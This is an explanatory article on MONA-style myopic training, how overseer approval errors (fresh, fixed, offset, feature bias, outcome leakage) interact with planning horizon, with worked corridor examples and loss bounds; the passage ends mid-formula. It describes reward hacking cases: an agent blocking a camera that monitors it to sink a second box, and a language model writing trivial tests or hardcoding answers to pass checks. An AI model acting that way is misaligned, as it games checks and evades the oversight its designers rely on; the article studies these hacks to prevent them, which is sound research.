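# Errors in approval feedback and the choice of planning horizon for myopic agents

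## Training an agent on approval over a limited horizon

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives numerical scores for its actions, and is adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scores come from a written rule or from people who judge the agent's work, and either source can be wrong. Whoever sets up the training also chooses the horizon, which is how many later scores count when the agent learns what to do now. Myopic training keeps the horizon short, in the strict case a single step. The agent then gets no credit for groundwork whose benefits come after the horizon, so an overseer has to supply the foresight by scoring each action on how much it seems likely to help. Researchers call this score approval. Errors in approval directly affect what the agent learns, and how much damage they do depends on the length of the horizon.

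### States, rewards and values

In a simple example, an agent stands in a corridor behind a box that is four pushes away from a hole at one end. The *state* is the position of the agent and the box. At each step the agent takes one of three *actions*, which are to push, wait or back away. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. It is −0.01 for every step, to discourage delay, plus 1 on the step that drops the box into the hole. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the box falls in or time runs out. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training is a search for a better policy.

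An agent that pushes four times in a row collects −0.01 three times and 0.99 once, for a total of 0.96. This is the value of the starting state under this policy. The *value function* gives each state the total reward the agent will collect from that state onward. The value is 0.97 after one push and 0.99 when the box is at the edge of the hole. If chance affects what happens, the value is an average over the ways the episode might continue.

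*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, defines the *discount factor*, written γ, as a number from 0 to 1 that balances near rewards against later ones. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 1 the starting state keeps its value of 0.96, and with γ = 0.9 it falls to about 0.69. With γ = 0 the agent is purely short-sighted, because only the next reward counts. At four pushes from the hole, all three moves earn −0.01, so training gives the agent no reason to push. Pushing earns more than the other moves only at the edge of the hole.

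### Why whole-episode training can teach the wrong thing

Training over the whole episode (ordinary RL, for short) solves that problem by passing rewards backwards. Once the agent learns that the last push earns a reward, the state before it gains value, then the state before that, until the first push has a high value too. This process reinforces unwanted behaviour that leads to reward just as effectively.

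*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, includes a small gridworld built around this danger. The gridworld has two boxes, a hole, and a camera that ends the episode when it sees a box go into the hole. The designers want one box in the hole, but the reward is 1 for every box, and an agent that first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight can go on to score with both. If this route takes fourteen moves, at a penalty of 0.01 each, the return is 2 − 0.14 = 1.86, compared with 0.96 for doing the task as intended. An agent that maximizes total return will therefore block the camera. Blocking it earns no reward by itself, and the agent favors it only because ordinary RL credits it with the reward for the second box.

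Reward hacking occurs when an agent gets high reward for behaviour that its designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a single-step reward hack, one undesired action earns high reward by itself. In a multi-step reward hack, an undesired strategy needs at least two steps to earn a high return. They define a step as ending whenever the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to.

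Another of their test environments allows both multi-step and single-step hacks. A language model first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. In the multi-step hack, it writes correct but trivial tests on the first turn so that trivial code passes on the second. In the single-step hack, which needs no preparation on the first turn, it writes code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer from a list.

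In a simple environment with two boxes and a camera, a designer who notices the exploit can patch the reward. Exploits are harder to notice in long strategies, because early steps can spoil the evidence people use to judge later ones and can lead to situations no human has met before. Farquhar and colleagues cite the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, which first looked like a blunder and later turned out to be brilliant. Go has an exact reward, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Where the reward is inexact, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is a discovery or an exploit.

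### The MONA objective

Their proposal, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, cuts the backward flow of reward and puts a judgement in its place. In each state the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. The estimate has to come from foresight. The overseer may think hard, consult others or ask the agent to explain itself, but should not score the action by watching what it actually led to, because that would let the later rewards back in. (Ways of producing approval differ in how strictly they keep to this.)

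If the overseer in the corridor scores each move by the value of the state it leads to, assuming sensible play from there on, pushing gets 0.97, waiting gets 0.96, and backing away gets 0.95, since the agent will have to walk back. After the 0.01 penalty for each move, the totals are 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, so a learner that looks one step ahead now pushes. When the camera is put back, a move that shoves a box in front of it gets a poor score, because it wastes time for an overseer who wants to sink one box. The reward for sinking a second box is not included in the learner's total for that move.

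In practice, this requires few changes to standard training. For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent play through an episode as usual, split the recorded episode into one-step episodes, add approval to the reward for each, and run an ordinary training update on them.

They also prove two results about approval. If approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, the one-step learner learns an optimal policy for the whole episode. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, the learner does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs measure success by the reward as written, so an overseer who perfectly predicted a faulty reward would approve of blocking the camera. The approval scores therefore have to reflect what the designer wants. In the gridworld they do, because the experimenters computed them from a policy that sinks a single box.

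Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what the training gives the agent an incentive to control, meaning what it could control directly to get a higher score. Under ordinary RL, this includes every later state and reward. Under MONA, it includes only the present state, reward and approval. An agent can therefore still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer right now, so single-step hacks remain possible. Their case for MONA, which they call pragmatic, rests on the premise that these hacks are easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. The argument holds only while each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

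### From one step to many

Between one step and the whole episode lies a range of settings. The M-step version of the objective adds up the immediate rewards of the next M steps and then adds approval once, for whatever lies beyond:

r(1) + γ·r(2) + … + γ^(M−1)·r(M) + approval at the end.

M is the optimization horizon. Setting M = 1 gives strict myopia, the MONA objective above. When M equals the length of the episode, the sum already contains every reward, so no later rewards need to be forecast through approval, and the method approaches ordinary RL. Definitions of M differ by one. The formula printed in *MONA* sums the M + 1 rewards from step i to step i + M and adds approval at step i + M + 1. The paper's gridworld experiments count M as the number of steps, so M = 1 is the MONA objective.

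A discount factor also limits foresight, but it reduces the weight on later rewards gradually, and that weight never reaches zero unless γ is 0. An M-step horizon can give nearby rewards full weight and excludes those beyond the horizon. When M exceeds 1, the excluded rewards still affect the present choice indirectly, through the agent's own later behaviour. What the agent will do two steps from now, for example, depends on training that counted rewards up to M steps beyond that point. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be milder than optimizing for those rewards outright, though they admit that the effect is hard to predict.

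Raising M usually makes the agent more capable and makes multi-step hacks more feasible, but there are exceptions. The same paper constructs a small decision problem in which a one-step learner earns a return of 91 and a two-step learner earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out badly on the third.

For the gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues add approval to the reward at every step, rather than only at the end, and then optimize the total over M steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent researcher's reproduction of that gridworld, also defines the objective as a sum of approvals, one for each step up to the horizon. The per-step and end-only objectives are identical at M = 1, but optimizing them over longer horizons can lead to opposite actions.

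Suppose the box in the corridor is again at the edge of the hole, M = 2, and the approval of each move is still the value of the state it leads to. Dropping the box in earns 0.99 and ends the episode, so its approval is 0. Waiting leads back to a state worth 0.99, so its approval is 0.99.

| How approval enters (M = 2, γ = 1) | Finish now | Wait one step, then finish | The learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
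| Once, at the end | 0.99 | −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98 | Finish |
| At every step | 0.99 | −0.01 + 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.97 | Wait |

With approval at every step, a learner that waits earns approval for being likely to reach the goal, and then more for reaching it. The sums are the same one step later, so it waits again and never puts the box in. Each of the overseer's forecasts is exactly right, but adding them up creates an incentive to wait. An overseer who scored the change in prospects would remove that incentive, because waiting would earn nothing. The two forms also differ in how many approval errors they include per plan. The end-of-horizon form includes one however large M is, while the every-step form includes up to M. A result about noise or bias under one form may therefore not apply to the other.

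### Myopic training and far-sighted behaviour

"Myopic" describes how an agent is trained, and the finished agent need not behave short-sightedly. The corridor agent looks only one step ahead in training but still carries the box all the way to the hole, because the overseer's scores favor the steps along that route. A one-step learner trained on any approval function A(s, a) over states and actions has exactly the same best actions as a far-sighted learner with a discount factor γ below 1 and the reward A(s, a) − γ·max A(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Approval can also teach any long-range plan that a reward can teach, provided that the overseer can foresee the plan's value.

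Long-range behaviour can also arise without being rewarded. Language models learn by predicting one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that MONA removes the incentive that RL creates for multi-step hacks. An agent that learned to favour such strategies elsewhere, for instance in earlier training, might still carry them out.

### Where the idea comes from

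The idea predates MONA. Farquhar and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with a similar target in his 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. His agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It has no further goal. Christiano accepted that such an agent would be limited to decisions that look good both to itself and to its overseer, but he expected mistakes to do limited damage in return. He thought a bored overseer who rates carelessly would get a listless agent, whereas a badly specified goal might produce one that works against its users. He offered this conjecture about approval error without experiments.

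Something close to approval training is already routine in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of tuning chatbots to people's preferences. The model writes a reply to a prompt, and the reply as a whole receives a score based on human ratings. Lambert describes this as usually a one-step problem. The prompt comes from a fixed collection, the reply does not determine the next prompt, and later scores do not count toward the reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, also notes that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent of one another. The rater typically judges the reply before anyone has acted on it. Training with a horizon of one reply, scored on how good it seems, is very nearly MONA with M = 1.

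RLHF still differs from MONA in some ways. A rater who asks only whether a reply reads well supplies little foresight. MONA can also mix in rewards from the environment, such as whether a program runs, and can increase M. Step size matters too, because RLHF counts even a reply of several thousand words as one step, which leaves plenty of room for a hack within it. RLHF's near-myopia is largely a by-product of the single-reply format, and developers now train models as agents that search, run code and read the results over many turns. *Agent-R1* (2025), a software framework for such training, treats each interaction with the environment as a separate step and allows rewards both along the way and at the end. Developers training agents over many turns have to choose how many earlier steps a reward can reinforce.

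With a perfect overseer, a horizon of one step would be enough, but real overseers make errors. In the corridor, the score for pushing is only 0.01 higher than the score for waiting, so an overseer whose scores vary by a tenth will often rank the two in the wrong order. A longer horizon lets the agent plan for the real reward for sinking the box, and noisier approval did require longer horizons in the gridworld. If the horizon is long enough, though, the agent can also plan to block the camera and score a second time. Which horizons work when the overseer makes errors?

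## Identifying the kind of error the overseer makes

Both the kind and the size of an overseer's errors affect how much they restrict the choice of horizon. An agent may learn the task from one overseer but never from another whose errors are just as large on average.

### Five ways for approval to go wrong

Suppose the corridor overseer's scores carry random Gaussian error with a standard deviation, or noise level, of ε = 0.1. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of ε√2, or about 0.14, so the overseer ranks waiting above pushing about 47% of the time.

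*Fresh error* differs each time the overseer judges, as when a rater's attention wanders. An agent that returns to the same state many times receives both high and low scores for each move, and if its training method averages over its experience, it can still learn that pushing is slightly better. *Fixed error* varies randomly between situations but is the same each time the overseer judges a given situation. If it makes the overseer rate waiting above pushing at some square of the corridor, it does so on every visit. An agent with a one-step horizon then waits there indefinitely, and more training reinforces this behavior. The noise in the MONA gridworld seems to be fixed error, since Farquhar and colleagues applied it to a value function and used the result as the approval function.

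An overseer who adds 0.2 to every score has a *constant offset*. In a single step, every action gains the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change if one action ends the episode and so receives no approval. At the edge of the hole, dropping the box in is worth 0.99 and waiting is worth 0.98, but if only waiting receives the extra 0.2, the agent waits. An offset also matters when someone compares approval with a fixed pass mark, because more actions then pass. It can add up over several steps, and people tend to give more positive reward than negative.

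Bias can also follow some *feature of the situation*, such as the length of an answer. In the MONA programming environment, the model that rates tests scores them for validity and correctness but not for how well they cover the problem. An agent can exploit fixed error only in the situations where it finds it, but it can exploit a pattern like this on every problem. The harm still depends on the horizon, because when trivial and thorough tests score equally, only a learner that also counts the next turn's reward has a reason to prefer the trivial ones. If the judge scored trivial tests higher, it would mislead a one-step learner too.

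Approval that *leaks information about outcomes* can be perfectly accurate, but it lets later rewards influence the agent again, however short the planning horizon. Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step reward hacking return when they based approval on simulated outcomes.

### What averaging removes

A designer can ask for several judgements of each move and average them. If the n judgements are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the fresh error from ε to ε/√n. A hundred judgements of each move reduce it from 0.1 to 0.01, but the overseer still ranks pushing and waiting in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 540 judgements of each move. Fixed error stays the same size however many judgements are averaged.

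Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both parts in models that estimate unknown quantities. They split each error into the model's overall bias μ, a part common to all its answers to one question (with variance A), and a remainder that changes from answer to answer (with variance B). The mean of N answers has an expected squared error of

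μ² + A + B/N,

and only the last term shrinks. In 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions, the part common to a question made up a median of 90.6% of the error variance. Averaging thirty answers therefore reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, where answers that were unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74–79%. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers within a team by 93% and left the fixed part as it was.

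Estimating a quantity is a different task from rating an action, so the share of fixed error in approval may be quite different from the share in the study. The study still shows that fixed error can contain a hidden pattern. All 15 models skewed their estimates toward about a million, and this bias accounted for a median of 17% of the error that averaging could not remove.

Adding different overseers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the standard formula: if k judges have biases with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, their average bias has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], which never falls below ρσ². At ρ = 0.9, twelve judges reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent judges would, but their averaged fresh error drops to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel looks much more reliable than it is.

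It also helps to have the same judges score every action. If a harsh judge scores pushing and a lenient one scores waiting, the difference in severity affects the ranking. In a derivation in *CyclicJudge* (2026), a fixed panel's average severity is the same for every item, so it is a constant offset that leaves the ranking unchanged. Even with a fixed panel, judges' different reactions to particular items can still reorder actions. For three model judges on 141 safety items, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance to general differences between judges and another 16.7% to these reactions.

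### Why the chosen action tends to be overrated

The agent picks the action with the highest score, so that score tends to be too high even if the errors average to zero over all actions. Among four equally good actions with independent Gaussian errors, the highest score is too high by 1.03ε on average, compared with 0.56ε for two actions and 1.54ε for ten. The overrating is smaller when the actions differ in quality. By Arbuzov's formula, it is multiplied by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality. With four actions and λ = 0.5, it is about 0.73ε.

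If the actions are equally good, the choice does no harm, although a designer may mistake the high approval for good performance. Performance suffers when the overseer overestimates a worse action and it is chosen over a better one. Selection also favours actions that the overseer understands poorly. In Arbuzov's auction example, a bidder with a perfect estimate beats nine noisy bidders only when all nine err low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. An action that the overseer judges exactly has the same chance of being chosen over nine equally good actions that the overseer judges badly.

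A longer horizon gives the agent more plans to choose from. With four moves per step, there are up to sixteen two-step plans. If sixteen plans are equally good and the overseer gives approval once at the end, with a separate error for each plan, the highest-rated plan is overrated by about 1.77ε. Averaging n judgements of each plan before the choice divides the overrating by √n if each judgement has a new, independent error, but has no effect if the error is the same every time.

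### How to tell them apart

The simplest check is to have the overseer judge the same action twice, without seeing the earlier score. The difference between the two scores has variance 2ε², so half the variance of these differences estimates the variance of the fresh error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes monitoring annotators this way, as an alternative to comparing them with experts. The time between judgments matters because standards drift. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated images after six months and agreed only moderately with the earlier ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers attributed the changes to a more critical eye rather than random noise.

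Repeating an overseer's evaluation doesn't reveal an error it makes every time. Comparing several overseers reveals errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of different models correlated at 0.59, so agreement between overseers is weak evidence that they are right.

The remaining check needs a held-out set of actions with recorded outcomes. The overseer scores these actions without seeing the outcomes. The average difference between the scores and the outcomes estimates the offset, and differences that rise or fall with some feature suggest bias. The variance that remains after subtracting ε²/n for fresh error is fixed error. The recorded outcomes have to measure what the designer wants, not just the reward as written.

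When outcomes are unavailable, expert labels can be used instead, though they also contain errors. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared its human raters with a more experienced team on 210 items and found an average accuracy of 91%. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether a model judge is consistent, and compares it with people only if it is.

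No accuracy check detects leakage, because leakage makes approval more accurate. To find it, a designer has to change the outcome while holding fixed everything the overseer could have known beforehand, and see whether the approval changes.

| Kind of error | Effect on a one-step choice | Effect of averaging | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Mistakes that vary between visits | Shrinks to ε/√n | Repeating the judgement |
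| Fixed | The same mistake on every visit | None | Held-out outcomes |
| Constant offset | None, if every action gets approval | None | The average miss on held-out outcomes |
| Bias that follows a feature | Favours actions with that feature | None, if all the judges share it | Misses that vary with the feature |
| Leaked outcomes | Brings back credit for later rewards | None | Changing only the outcome |

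### Measured error in people and models

People often contradict themselves, and not always at random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared ratings that the same annotator gave to near-identical material. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs of these ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 16.7% of the ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

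In PluriHarms, the inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be a statistical effect of careless answers, which tend toward the middle of a bounded scale and so lower the average for prompts that deserve a high score. Either way, a designer who treats such inconsistency as harmless fresh error will get biased approval. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that repeat tests miss an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

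Model judges can be highly consistent and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, repeating comparisons and swapping the order of the two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest agreement with itself, at 0.992 out of 1. But its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. The share it gave to the first answer was 19 percentage points away from an even split, compared with 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 21 models showed more than a negligible preference for longer answers under the one set of instructions tested.

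Norman and colleagues ran the judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. This makes verdicts repeatable, but any remaining error also repeats, and neither averaging nor further training can remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers fifty times at temperature 1, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, and it took eleven votes to recover the fifty-vote majority with 95% probability. The median task had a rate of 4–6%, while the worst reached 56% with one of the judges. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order, so the average rate is probably higher than for clear-cut pairs and may include some position bias. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, even their most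 reliable judge gave the same verdict three times running in only 61.3% of cases.

### How experimenters simulate error

Most experiments on noisy feedback use simulated overseers, because the experimenter then knows the true reward and can set the noise level. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback across ten simulated tasks, mostly robot locomotion and driving: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for clusters of similar situations, and comparisons between clusters. A program derived the feedback from the true reward or from expert agents. The researchers added noise to the feedback, trained a reward model on it, and used that model to train an agent.

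Each noisy rating came from a Gaussian centred on the true rating and cut off at the ends of the scale. Noisy comparisons came from adding noise to the underlying returns and reversing the preference if their order changed, which mostly affects close pairs. Ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than cluster scores did. The agents often still performed surprisingly well, and moderate noise sometimes improved performance, though the swimming task was sensitive to noise.

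The cut-off biases this noise. With a standard deviation of 5, a true 10 averages about 6.6 and a true 1 about 4.4, so good behaviour is rated too low and bad behaviour too high. The reward model also changes the kind of error. Each label has its own random error, and training the model on 10,000 labels smooths much of it away, but the remaining error is fixed by the time the agent trains on the reward model.

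Metz and colleagues acknowledge that additive Gaussian noise is a simple assumption, that real feedback may contain various biases, and that their method may underestimate misclicks and misunderstandings. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, had already simulated one such bias, in which annotators give more weight to the latest part of what they see. Their correction method treats wrong labels as rare outliers. Its guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it does not cover a bias that affects a constant share of judgements.

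The simulated raters in Metz and colleagues' work also never have to forecast. They score segments of up to fifty steps by the reward the agent collected, whereas an overseer in MONA has to judge an action before its consequences are known.

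## Estimating the shortest horizon that gives a competent agent

The planning horizon an agent needs to compensate for an overseer's errors depends on how large the errors are and how harmful a delay is.

### Exact approval needs only one step

Farquhar and colleagues prove their two results about approval with a standard argument about value functions. Write V*(s) for the value of state s under an optimal policy, and let the approval of an action be γ·V*(s′), where s′ is the state the action leads to. The one-step learner then chooses the action that maximizes

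r(s, a) + γ·V*(s′).

The highest value this sum can reach is V*(s), because the best an agent can do from s is to take the best first action and carry on optimally. The learner's choice therefore satisfies V*(s) = r(1) + γ·V*(s′). The same equation holds at s′, which gives

V*(s) = r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·V*(s″).

Repeating the substitution until the episode ends leaves only the rewards the learner collects. The learner's policy therefore has value V*(s), so the policy is optimal. If the next state is random, each term becomes an average and the argument still works.

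For the second result, let V(s) be the value under some expert's policy, and let approval be γ·V(s′). The expert's own action scores exactly V(s), so the learner's choice scores at least as much:

V(s) ≤ r(1) + γ·V(s′) ≤ r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·V(s″) ≤ …

The chain ends with the learner's own return, so that return is at least V(s). Farquhar and colleagues describe this as one step of improvement over the expert, whereas imitation makes none.

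An agent with a one-step horizon can do much better than a bad expert. In a corridor without a box or a camera, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step, with no discounting. The far wall is ten steps from the goal. An expert who moves left and right at random from five cells away needs 75 steps on average, so that state is worth only 0.25 under the expert's policy. The cell one step closer to the goal is worth 0.36, and the cell one step farther away is worth 0.16. A learner that follows these values walks straight to the goal and earns 0.95, because it only needs the approval to rank the moves correctly.

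### What a wrong forecast can cost

Now let the overseer's estimate of V* be wrong by at most e in every state. At worst, it is e too low for the state that the best action leads to and e too high for the state that some other action leads to. Both estimates count one step ahead, so the learner can give up as much as 2γe in a single decision. If this happens at every step, the losses add up to

2γe·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γe / (1 − γ).

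Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, published this limit on the damage.

An agent with a longer horizon scores each plan by adding its M discounted rewards to γ^M times the overseer's estimate for the state where the plan ends. It takes the first action of the best plan, discards the rest and plans again from the new state. Control engineers have long run chemical plants this way, and Bertsekas (2024) points out in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that the chess program AlphaZero has nearly the same design.

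The one-step limit extends to such an agent. As Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, explain, planning M steps ahead gives the same first action as planning one step ahead with a better estimate, which comes from M − 1 rounds of exact lookahead. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. The error that remains is at most γ^(M−1)·e, so the agent loses at most

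2γ^M·e / (1 − γ).

The middle column below gives this limit for γ = 0.95 and e = 0.1. The right-hand column is based on a stronger assumption, explained further down.

| Horizon M | Most the agent can lose if it plans again after every action | Most it can lose if one fixed policy is optimal over M steps from every state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.017 |

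Solving for M gives the horizon that guarantees a loss of no more than L:

M ≥ ln(2e / ((1 − γ)·L)) / ln(1/γ).

For a loss of 0.1 in the same example, M has to be 72. Halving the overseer's error reduces M by only 13 or 14 steps, because M depends on the logarithm of the error. The discount factor matters much more. At γ = 0.99, halving the error reduces M by 69 steps.

These figures hold only if the rewards inside the plan are right and the agent finds the best M-step plan. Also, e must be at least as large as the worst error in any state, which can be far larger than the typical error. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the corridor has a hundred cells, the largest error is usually about 0.27, and the one-step limit rises from 3.8 to about 10. The formula also assumes that approval counts once, at the end of the plan, so for M above 1 it does not apply to the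 MONA gridworld, which adds approval at every step.

The analysis so far covers the worst case, and most problems are easier. In the corridor with γ = 0.95, the difference between reaching the goal at once and waiting forever is only about 1.2, so the formula gives no useful limit on the loss until M reaches 24. The agent chooses wrongly only when the error in a comparison exceeds the gap between the best action and the next best. Ten cells from the goal, walking on is worth 0.55 and waiting a step first is worth 0.5125, a gap of 0.0375 that widens as the agent gets closer. At M = 33 the approval errors can shift the comparison by no more than 0.037, so an agent that starts within ten cells walks straight to the goal and loses nothing, although the general formula still allows a loss of 0.74.

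The one-step limit is the tightest that holds for every problem, although *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a chapter of online notes, calls it quite likely loose. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) constructs a problem that reaches the limit. An agent moves along two parallel rows of cells and chooses at each step which row to enter next. Each visit to a cell costs 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row. The true future cost is therefore 0 from any top cell and 1 from any bottom cell. The overseer estimates it as slightly more than 0.5 from the top and slightly less than 0.5 from the bottom. Each estimate is off by only about 0.5, but the bottom row now looks better. The one-step agent therefore enters the bottom row every time, and at γ = 0.95 its total cost is 19, which equals 2γe/(1 − γ) for e = 0.5.

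A two-step agent performs perfectly in this problem. Its plan includes the real cost of the first cell it enters, so it chooses the top row. The plan ends in the bottom row, where the overseer's estimate misleads it, but the agent replans before it gets there.

The right-hand column of the table uses a second theorem by Sun and colleagues, which limits the loss to 2γ^k·e/(1 − γ^k) for a horizon of k steps. The theorem applies only to a fixed policy that does as well as possible over k steps from every state, and such a policy may not exist. In the two-row problem with k = 2, for example, the plan made at one cell is to drop to the bottom row from the next cell, but the plan made at that next cell is to stay on top, so no fixed policy can follow both. The middle column is the safer guide unless the designer knows that such a policy exists.

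### Two kinds of error in a corridor

Without a discount, the general limit is infinite, and only the penalty for delay pushes the agent toward the goal. This case can still be worked out for the corridor, where the true value is 1 minus 0.01 for each remaining step. A step forward is therefore worth 0.02 more than a step back.

If each option has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 0.14. This is seven times the gap, so an agent with a one-step horizon picks the wrong direction about 44% of the time. If the errors are the same on every visit, an agent that reaches a cell where it picks the wrong direction moves back and forth forever. From five cells away, it reaches the goal only if it picks the right direction in all five cells, which happens about 5% of the time.

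A longer horizon makes the options easier to tell apart. Far from the goal, ten steps forward and ten steps back end twenty cells apart, and the first plan is worth 0.20 more. With the same error on each of the two final scores, the agent prefers the worse plan about 8% of the time. In practice, it can also choose plans that end in between, and a large enough error could make any of them score highest.

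The overseer's scoring method can widen the gap too. The wandering expert's values for the cell ahead and the cell behind differ by 0.20, and a one-step agent that receives those values with the same noise is also wrong only 8% of the time. A move in the wrong direction adds only two steps when the expert never wastes a step, but a wandering expert takes much longer to recover from it. So an overseer who assumes clumsy play after the agent's move may give more usable scores than one who assumes perfect play, at least in a problem where both rank the moves in the same order.

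In the other case, the overseer consistently overrates one cell by 0.2, and approval counts once, at the end of the horizon. The agent is in that cell, D steps from the goal, and is allowed to stand still.

- If it stands still for M steps, the plan scores −0.01·M + (1 − 0.01·D) + 0.2.
- If it walks toward the goal, the plan scores 1 − 0.01·D, whether or not it arrives within M steps.

Standing still scores higher as long as 0.01·M is less than 0.2. The agent plans again after each step with the same result, so it never leaves. At M = 20 the two plans tie, and from M = 21 it walks on. The distance D cancels out. For the agent to walk on, M must exceed the overrating divided by the penalty for one step of delay, so here doubling the error doubles this threshold. If the step penalty were halved, M would have to exceed 40.

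Some longer horizons are worse than short ones. Suppose an agent starts five cells past the overrated cell, on the goal's side. With M = 1, its plans don't reach the overrated cell, and it walks to the goal. With M = 10, it can plan to go back and collect the inflated score, and because that plan scores higher than walking on, it returns to the cell and stays there. If the goal is far enough away, the agent turns back from as many as nine cells past the overrated cell. A designer who tries M = 1 and then M = 10 could reasonably conclude that a longer horizon hurts, even though the right setting is above 20.

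Underrating the cell is much less harmful than overrating it, because an agent can often plan a path through the cell without ending there. If the overseer scores the cell 0.2 too low, a one-step agent standing in front of it does not enter. A two-step agent can plan to end on the other side, where the approval is correct, so it walks through.

To apply this to a real task, a designer needs to know how much the overseer overrates the most attractive stopping point relative to the path ahead, and how much reward the agent loses per step of delay. The designer can estimate the first from held-out outcomes. The second is often close to zero in tasks with no explicit penalty for delay, and then even a small overrating can require a very long horizon. Increasing the per-step penalty shortens the required horizon, but a large enough penalty would also encourage the agent to finish early with a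 poor result.

### Learning from imperfect guidance

Researchers have studied the same trade-off to make learning faster, without considering reward hacking. Sun and colleagues wanted an agent to learn from an expert without being limited to the expert's level. They take an estimate of the future cost from each state and add its change over each step to the real cost of that step. Over a window of k steps, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the real cost of the k steps plus the estimate for the final state, minus the estimate for the starting state, which is constant. An overseer who scores each step by the change in prospects therefore gives the agent the same incentives as one who gives approval once, at the end.

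They tested this on simulated control tasks. They trained an expert by ordinary RL, fitted a value function to recordings of its behaviour, and gave the learner only that value function, which was bound to be imperfect. In the four continuous tasks (two pendulums and two moving robots), a one-step learner achieved very little, and good performance required a window of about 20–30% of the full episode. On a hard version of Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing up a two-part arm within 200 steps, windows of 50 and 100 steps clearly beat full-length training. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, the one-step learner did well on average.

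These results fit the theory, but they do not measure how the necessary window grows with error, because Sun and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the guidance within a task. They believe the estimates were much less accurate in the continuous tasks, whose recordings cover only a small part of the possible states, but those tasks also differ from the simpler ones in other ways. The 20–30% share comes from four simulations and should not serve as a general rule.

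Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon gradually instead of cutting it off. They start with a guess h(s) at the value of each state and a setting λ between 0 and 1. The agent receives

r + (1 − λ)·γ·h(s′)

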